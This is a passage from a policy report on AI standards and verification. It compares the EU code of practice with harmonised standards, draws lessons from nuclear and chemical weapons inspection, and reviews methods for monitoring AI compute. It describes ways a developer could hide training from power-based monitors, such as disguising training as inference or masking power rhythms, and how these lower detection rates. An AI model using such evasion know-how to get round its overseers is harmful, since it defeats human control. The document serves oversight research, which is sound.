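| Result | One standard cited by October 2026 | Complete in July 2025 |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance, without the presumption |

The comparison somewhat favours the code. Its chairs wrote one document for a few dozen developers at most, and they started after the AI Act was final. JTC 21 has to produce a set of standards for products as different as exam software and medical devices. But even if we count only from the Act's publication in July 2024, the first harmonised standard took 27 months, about three times as long as the code. Much of the difference arises because the chairs could hear an objection and reject it, whereas a committee has to negotiate and then ballot its members.

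The code, however, has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament briefing notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, and that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, so no replacement for the code is on the way. Developers can also refuse to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta did not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Those that refuse must still obey the law and find another way to show that they do. Companies have some influence over the text because the code depends on them signing voluntarily, and the chairs held separate workshops with them during the drafting.

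Quick drafting also leaves questions for later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than 15 months after the code, is a full report on how developers should interpret one of the code's commitments. Commitment 8 requires a developer to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report offers a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Even so, developers had a usable text throughout those months, while makers of high-risk systems had none.

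### Who sits in the committees

Most of JTC 21's experts come from industry. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged this in a January 2025 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Commission said more than 200 experts were registered and called industry's majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standard setting, describes independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded.

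The committee needs industry's knowledge, but the public should be able to find out who is contributing it and for whom, and at present it cannot. When the campaign group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, and they attend its meetings and comment on drafts. The Commission therefore knew enough to defend the industry majority but could not show how large it was. ICAO similarly lacks information about national delegates who work for companies.

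According to the European Ombudsman, JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists only with participants, and the Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons not to publish the minutes. The AI Standards Hub says that until the first drafts went out for public comment, outsiders had to follow the standards by piecing together minutes and draft work programmes. Such secrecy is hard to justify for texts that become part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The campaign group has also asked that consultants disclose their clients, which would take little effort and could be done without losing any expertise.

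Some national bodies charge experts a fee to join a standards committee, but the main demand is time. An expert who gives one day a week to a three-year project spends roughly 150 working days on it, usually without pay from the committee. A large company can make this part of somebody's job, but a small firm, charity or university often cannot. The EU offers some grants to help with this through a programme called StandICT.eu. Standards matter a good deal to small firms, because a ready-made standard spares them from working out what the law requires. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

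Poorer states face the same problem on a larger scale. In SC 42 every participating country has one vote, so Kenya's would count as much as America's if both took part. But members vote on a text that experts have already written, and those experts come from countries that can spare them. ISO and IEC normally require at least four or five participating members to supply experts before a project starts. They can waive this if very few countries have the knowledge, which is nearly true of frontier AI. Two or three countries could then write a standard and put it to the rest for a vote.

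ISO has tried to help developing countries participate through "twinning", in which their standards bodies work with those of richer countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that ISO and the IEC also sell most of their standards, so a regulator in a poor country may have to pay to read a standard it had no part in writing.

Countries outside Europe have no vote in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC bring together the national bodies of 34 European countries, Euronews reported. Yet the AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An Indian or Kenyan company that wants European customers will have a strong reason to follow standards its government could not vote on.

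### Measuring capabilities that keep changing

There is no settled way to measure whether a frontier AI model can help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A technical standard usually depends on a settled way to measure something. Laboratories agree how to test a battery, for instance, and rule-makers can then argue about what limit to set. More money and wider membership would not remove this obstacle, which is specific to frontier AI.

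A standard test for such a capability would have to specify the tasks, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, how much computing power it can use and who grades the answers. Each choice can change the result. A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt may succeed in one of twenty, and a tester who stops early will report that the model is safe. Tests also lose their usefulness over time. This largely happened to the mathematics test FrontierMath within the time that ISO allows for writing a standard.

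Standard setters can do useful work before testing methods are settled. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* summarises a 2024 plan by NIST, the American standards agency. The plan listed terminology, shared testing practices and plans for responding to incidents as ready for standardisation, and methods for interpreting how models work as needing more research. A committee could, for example, require every tester to report the number of attempts and the computing budget without fixing either. Readers could then compare results, and the requirement would still apply if the tests changed.

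The Code of Practice deals with the problem by leaving the method open. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must use state-of-the-art methods, but they choose the tests and define the level of risk they will accept, subject to the AI Office's supervision. This keeps the code from going out of date quickly, but two developers can follow it and reach results that nobody can compare. Commitment 8, which requires companies to put someone in charge of a risk, does not have this weakness, because an official can check compliance without measuring the risk.

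### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are well placed to develop common methods, since they test models themselves and answer to governments. Britain's institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, which spreads shared methods without a committee. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compared three groups of countries in which institutes could work on standards. It rated a group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a worldwide group based on SC 42 the other way round. A group that included the United States and China fell in between on speed and legitimacy. The paper suggested the like-minded group for setting safety thresholds, which depend on how much risk a society will accept. That may be the quickest way to set a threshold, but other countries would have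 little reason to adopt it.

In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of institutes. By July 2025 it had run three joint testing exercises. These resemble what standards bodies call interlaboratory tests, in which several laboratories apply one method to the same sample to see whether their results agree. ISO/IEC consider such tests important enough to pause a project's deadlines while they take place.

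In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, ability in several languages and tendency to make things up. They found that small differences in method could affect the scores. This is a problem for rules that set a numerical threshold, because a model near the threshold could pass or fail depending on who ran the test.

Singapore's institute led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers varied with the language and the type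 of harm, so testers cannot safely rely on automated grading without human checks. A standard written and tested only in English would have missed both problems. The exercise also gave Kenya, which has no frontier developer, a practical part in shaping the method.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Methods for testing agents were so new that the participants focused on problems with the tests instead of ranking the models. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes this work better than the "safety institutes" in its old name.

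The joint tests are the most direct contribution so far to the measurement methods that standards lack, but they have covered the easier cases. None of the three exercises tested whether models could help with biological weapons. To test this, the institutes would have to share dangerous test questions and results that their governments may classify, and they would need closer access to developers' most capable models than a public release provides.

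## How nuclear and chemical inspection works

AI safety institutes can test only the models that developers release or agree to share. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have stronger rights, because states have agreed by treaty to let them in. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the measures the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each state concludes its own agreement with the IAEA, based on a 1972 model text reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

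Inspection is most thorough in countries without nuclear weapons, because the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept it voluntarily and only in part. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States covered only selected facilities, and that these states could withdraw material from safeguards.

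### From declaration to referral

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state | Lists its nuclear material and describes each facility |
| Accounting | The state and plant operators | Record and report every change in the stock |
| Seals and cameras | IAEA | Show whether anyone has moved material between visits |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors | Check the records and measure the material themselves |
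| Evaluation | IAEA staff | Compare all the evidence and draw a conclusion |
| Report | IAEA Director General | Informs the 35-nation Board of Governors |
| Referral | Board of Governors | Can report the state to the UN Security Council |

A state's first inventory is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It must then report changes in the stock within 30 days of the end of each month in which they occur. To keep these accounts, the state divides its facilities into areas where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators periodically compare what the books show with what they actually find. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

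material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If staff measure only 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. The IAEA therefore has to give the limits of accuracy with each figure. If a very large plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.1%, the error alone would be 8 kg, which the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

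With seals and cameras, inspectors do not have to measure everything again at each visit. If the seal on a storeroom is intact and the camera recorded nobody entering, they can rely on their last measurement. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". Once it is lost, inspectors have to measure the stock again.

On a routine inspection, inspectors examine the plant's records, take their own measurements and obtain duplicate samples. They must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. They may make some visits unannounced. They can go only to agreed points in the plant, and state officials may accompany them. A state can reject individual inspectors, although the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board.

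If the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may include locations beyond those covered by routine inspections. It needs the state's agreement for this extra access, unless its Board decides the matter is essential and urgent and calls on the state to act. Even then, inspectors cannot force their way in. When the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

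IAEA staff then compare the state's reports with the plant's records and the inspectors' own results. They look for anomalies such as refused access, broken seals or a large discrepancy in the accounts. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can report the state to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The burden of proof is therefore largely on the state. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but does not have to prove that the state diverted anything. This is sensible, because a government that has hidden material also controls most of the evidence. The state can take other disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not this finding.

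### How quantities set the timetable

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must detect its loss. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

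The glossary also estimates the "conversion time" a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. An older edition of the IAEA's glossary, from 2001, sets goals for how quickly to detect a diversion, and these roughly follow the conversion times.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
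|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals determine how often inspectors visit. Inspectors need to check a store of plutonium about once a month, because a yearly visit would be far too late. They can check spent reactor fuel every three months, because a state would first have to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive waste. Even monthly checks do not guarantee a warning in time, since a well-prepared state might convert stolen plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days. The monthly goal is a compromise between detecting theft quickly and avoiding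 the cost of constant inspection.

The significant quantity also affects how much inspectors check at each visit. The 2001 glossary gives 90% as the "high" probability of detection used in planning samples. Suppose a store has 100 identical cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. A thief would have to empty ten cans to get 8 kg. Inspectors who open 20 cans at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one. If each can held 4 kg, the thief would need only two, and inspectors would have to open 69 for the same chance.

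States also negotiated a ceiling on routine inspections. In the model agreement, the yearly maximum for a large plant that handles plutonium is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the number of kilograms of plutonium the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. This maximum is never less than 450 inspector-days. A plant with 900 kg could receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, and one with four times as much plutonium could receive only twice as many. For uranium, E is less than the number of kilograms, by a factor that depends on enrichment. The ceiling for an ordinary reactor is 50 inspector-days a year.

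The IAEA has since moved towards a plan for each state, based on the routes by which that state could obtain weapons material. But Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (November 2026) reported that IAEA guidelines still called for monthly verification of highly enriched uranium.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Material accounting works only for material that a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to better detect undeclared activities. The programme led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can accept on top of its basic agreement.

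A state that accepts the protocol must also describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, and the manufacture of certain equipment, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It must report exports of such equipment too, so the IAEA can compare what one country sent with what another received.

Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already visiting the site for another inspection, they can give two hours' notice, or sometimes less. Two hours leaves little time to dismantle equipment or clean a laboratory well enough to remove all traces of uranium.

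The protocol restricts what inspectors can do at locations that a state has not declared, although news reports often describe it as allowing snap inspections anywhere. Inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface. If the samples do not settle the question, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent places or by other means. The protocol also bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so the agency needs a reason for each visit.

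States can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help others build weapons. They might cover a control panel or keep inspectors out of part of a room. Inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. The IAEA and the state can easily disagree about how much access that requires, but the principle is useful because it lets a state protect a secret without closing the whole building.

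At the end of 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, and another 12 had signed it but not brought it into force. If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state that has accepted the protocol, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce routine inspections at some of that state's facilities.

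### Saudi Arabia's bargain

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so inspectors' access in a country depends on what its government will accept and what other governments offer in return. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia reached an agreement on civil nuclear power that would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. Saudi Arabia did not have to accept the protocol, though it does have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers inspections of declared facilities.

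Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the Additional Protocol the "ideal setup" but said Saudi Arabia would instead grant additional powers over uranium enrichment, the conversion step before it, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). He said these powers would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol. *Saudi Arabia could give UN nuclear watchdog greater inspection powers* (Martin, 2026) presents the concession as part of Saudi Arabia's effort to get the deal approved in the United States and answer its critics.

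By 18 November, Grossi was calling the inspection terms of the planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). American lawmakers had not yet approved the deal.

Grossi's assessment is hard to check because he did not explain the extra powers in detail. Strong powers at a declared enrichment plant would help, but the protocol mainly helps inspectors find activities a state has not declared, and extra powers limited to particular activities may do much less for that. The head of an inspectorate also has good reason to welcome whatever access he can get, since the alternative may be the basic agreement alone.

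Martin reports that the deal is expected to let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to nearly 20%. That is just below the IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium, so under the 2001 goals inspectors would aim to detect a diversion within a year instead of a month. But enriching natural uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A negotiated limit just under a threshold can therefore leave a state close to a weapon while inspectors still follow the slower timetable.

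A state can also withdraw access it granted as part of a deal. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It began applying the protocol in 2016 under a deal with major powers, but the deal broke down after the United States left in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, including the nuclear powers. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verify the destruction of declared weapons and make routine visits to chemical plants. Article IX also gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, whether declared or not.

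The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border or airport, and it cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, at least 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours of receiving the request that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision.

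An IAEA special inspection at an undeclared site needs the state's consent or action by the Board. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless a very large majority of the Executive Council objects, so those who want to stop it have to gather the votes. A state with only 10 allies on the Council could not block one.

The inspected state still has some time and control. It can negotiate the site's boundary and take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let inspectors in. Together with the 12 hours' notice, this gives it up to five days. Inspectors can monitor the exits during much of this period, which makes it harder to remove large equipment. Once inspectors are in, the state can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering papers or logging off computers. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to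 extend it.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because OPCW officials cannot start one themselves. A government has to accuse another publicly, give the information behind its suspicion, and accept the diplomatic consequences. If that information came from a spy or an intercepted call, the request may reveal the source. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has moved the evidence, that state can claim innocence and may demand an inspection in return. The Council can also consider making a state that abused the procedure pay some of the cost.

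Governments have had less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples collected in Britain but did not demand an inspection in Russia. In Syria, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions to investigate reports of chemical attacks. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as supporters argue, but this is difficult to test, and the threat becomes less convincing the longer nobody uses it. A right of access is much less useful if only governments can invoke it and all of them have reasons not to.

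### Intelligence services inside UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify this, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had lost the war and accepted terms that let UNSCOM go almost anywhere in the country.

UNSCOM depended heavily on national governments, which lent it many of its inspectors and continued to pay their salaries. It also needed intelligence, because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it, and from the mid-1990s some inspectors secretly listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how security forces were moving evidence to evade inspection.

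American intelligence also used the inspections for its own purposes. In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that the United States had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to listen to Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraqi officials had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often as an excuse for obstruction, and the report gave them good grounds for the accusation. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let it return.

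In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but would not trade inspection results for them. UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American investigators later found no stockpiles either.

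Blix's arrangement was a clear improvement, because inspectors cannot find hidden sites without outside information, and governments often have the best information. Accepting tips is still risky, since a government can steer inspectors towards its rivals or supply false leads. Inspectors can test a tip by visiting the site, but an inspected state has no comparable way to check whether information about its own facilities has reached a foreign military.

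The IAEA's model agreement has strict confidentiality rules. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any state, except that it can give its Board specific information the Board needs. The Board could not judge compliance without this exception, but its members are governments, and some may be enemies of the inspected state.

### Iran, where governments vote on the inspectors' findings

IAEA inspectors can report what they found and what they could not verify. The Board of Governors decides, by a simple majority of the members voting, whether that amounts to non-compliance. The Security Council decides how to respond, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

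Iran has been through all these stages. After the IAEA had spent years investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because it had failed to explain them. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

In June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, calling on Iran to admit inspectors and account for its uranium, but still did not refer Iran to the Security Council, as Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported. On 1 September the IAEA reported that it could not verify the status of the facilities Iran had closed to it, or the material associated with them.

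On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* names Russia, China and Niger as the opponents. Iran complained that the Board had acted without consensus. A consensus rule would have prevented the referral because Russia and China opposed it.

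They can still block action in the Security Council. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the two countries and Iran jointly stated that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. After the Board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. This time the Council is unlikely to act. In October Grossi told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but Iran did not let them back into the bombed sites.

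Russia and China have a point that the vote was political, since most of the governments that voted have interests in the dispute. But the vote rested on a technical finding that inspectors could not verify what was at the sites because they could not see them. Governments could accept that finding without trusting American or Israeli intelligence.

As of late November 2026, the IAEA had been without access to the bombed facilities for more than 17 months. Iran had allowed occasional inspections at undamaged sites, but in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 12–15 September. Its working reactor uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade.

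The most serious gap concerns Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% before the June 2025 attacks. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is why the IAEA estimates that it would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but does not know how much survived in total. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should have checked this material every month.

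Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before the visit could take place. According to a confidential IAEA report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets.

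Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. According to the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran also objects that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, with no guarantee that it would not use the information to attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said Grossi had made clear that there was no technical obstacle to access.

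Iran's fear is reasonable, given that the United States has bombed its nuclear sites and sits on the Board that receives the IAEA's reports. It does not justify shutting inspectors out indefinitely. The model agreement lets a state limit access when unusual circumstances require it, but requires the state and the IAEA to promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. In November the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

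## What inspecting AI would require

Nuclear inspectors look for material that a state could turn into a weapon. AI inspectors might check what a model can do, how much computing power a developer used and for what purpose, or whether a developer follows its stated safety practices. Each check needs different evidence and puts different secrets at risk.

| Check | What inspectors need to see | Who holds it | Secrets at risk |
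|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips, records of their use, power and network readings | Chipmakers, data-centre operators, developers | Training methods, customers' activities, locations of sites |
| Capabilities | The model with and without safeguards, and evidence that customers get the same one | The developer | The model's weights and the inspectors' test questions |
| Safety practices | Internal policies, decision records, incident reports, staff | The developer's managers and employees | Unreleased models, security weaknesses |

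An inspectorate that made only one of these checks would miss a lot. Records of computing power can reveal a secret training run but show little about how dangerous the resulting model is. Capability tests measure that danger, but only for models that inspectors know about. Documents and interviews may reveal hidden models, but the company controls most of what inspectors see.

### Counting chips and checking what they did

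Two reports explain how inspectors could check computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each method could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine the methods. Both start with chips because chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Large-scale AI development needs thousands of specialised chips for months, whereas data and algorithms take up very little space and electricity has many other uses.

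As with nuclear material, inspection would begin with declarations. Companies would declare which large groups of chips, called clusters, they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work really took place.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- Nobody left a large cluster out of the declarations.

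Baker and colleagues point out that anyone trying to cheat will exploit the weakest check. Excellent monitoring of declared sites therefore has limited use if inspectors cannot find undeclared ones.

The most advanced new chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip's identity at the factory and later check random samples in data centres. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had removed chips between visits.

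The chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company but identified the data centres for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

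Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. The most thorough method is to re-run samples of the declared work. The developer keeps a detailed record of a training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors repeat a few short segments to check that they get the same results. This takes far less computing power than the original run, but it requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would therefore have to work in a data centre that both sides trusted to be secure, and nobody has built one for this purpose.

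Network monitoring exposes less information than some other inspection methods. Devices called taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors could check whether it matches what the declared work should produce. The strongest version of this monitoring would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment.

A simpler method is to limit data traffic between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, whereas a group of about 128 can answer text queries with only a slow connection to the outside. If inspectors confirm that the connections are slow, they can largely rule out a big training run without reading any code. The limit would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video, and it will become less reliable as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

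Chips could also record their own activity. This would give inspectors the fullest view, but they would have to trust hardware that the inspected party holds and may have designed. Baker and colleagues report that hardware security has a poor record, including a case in which a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security chip. They calculate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips, roughly the number NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

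Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A violator would have to keep that many people quiet or use a much smaller group. Inspectors could limit interviews to agreed topics to protect trade secrets. But nobody knows how often either method would work against a government that vets and watches its staff. Both will also become less useful as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is doing.

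| Method | Time until ready, as Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Power readings compared with approved work | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | 1–5 years |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
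| Secure monitoring processors fitted beside AI chips | 2–5 years |

These estimates assume strong political support, so the later items are not two years closer even though two years have passed. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Meters built into chips, for instance, might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough.

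Governments can make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who can read the code on a cluster does not need a sophisticated sensor to tell what the cluster is doing. This gives Scher and Thiergart some optimism. Access does make inspection more feasible, but states that distrust each other enough to need inspection are also the least likely to let each other read their code.

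### Recognising training from its electricity use

Power readings are attractive because inspectors can take them with their own equipment and without seeing any code. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested how much can be learned from such readings. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a high-end AI chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. For each model, they recorded three forms of training as well as inference, which is the use of a finished model.

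They then built a classifier that first decided whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models not used to build it, while guessing "training" every time would have been right 55% of the time. Training was recognizable mainly because the chip draws less power at the end of each step, when the model's weights are updated. Inference has no similar drop.

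Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training they had disguised as inference. A classifier prepared for disguises caught nearly all of it, although one type required an extra detection rule. The disguises slowed training considerably.

This is good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but inspectors could not count on 97% accuracy in a data centre. The study used one chip and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. By design, every training recording contained at least one complete update. The inference jobs only processed prompts, although generating text is a large part of what chatbots do.

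A probe on every chip would also mean millions of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. The researchers wrote a program that tracks this rhythm even when the pace drifts.

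| Test on simulated data | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute reading, no attempt to hide | At least 96% | 1% of readings |
| Five-minute reading, most effective attempt to hide | As little as 27% | 1% of readings |
| Full day, most effective attempt to hide | At least 87% | 0.1% of runs |

If inspectors reacted separately to each of a day's 288 five-minute readings, an innocent site would set off almost three false alarms a day. With the full-day test, they could watch 1,000 innocent sites and expect about one false alarm a day. That is manageable if inspectors respond to an alarm with a question rather than an accusation.

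In small training experiments, a developer who used the most effective hiding method also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre and had no readings from a real one. Their detector also responds to any strong, regular rhythm, so some work unrelated to training can set it off. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that measured false alarms in this kind of monitoring. The simulation is a useful start, but someone now needs to take measurements at a working facility.

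### Testing the right model

Inspectors who test a model's capabilities need to know that it is the model the developer deploys, not a less capable version. A developer can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from a model's weights and code. If the tested and deployed models have the same fingerprint, they are the same. Even a small change produces a different fingerprint. Developers often adjust models between outside testing and release, so the rules would have to specify which changes require a new test.

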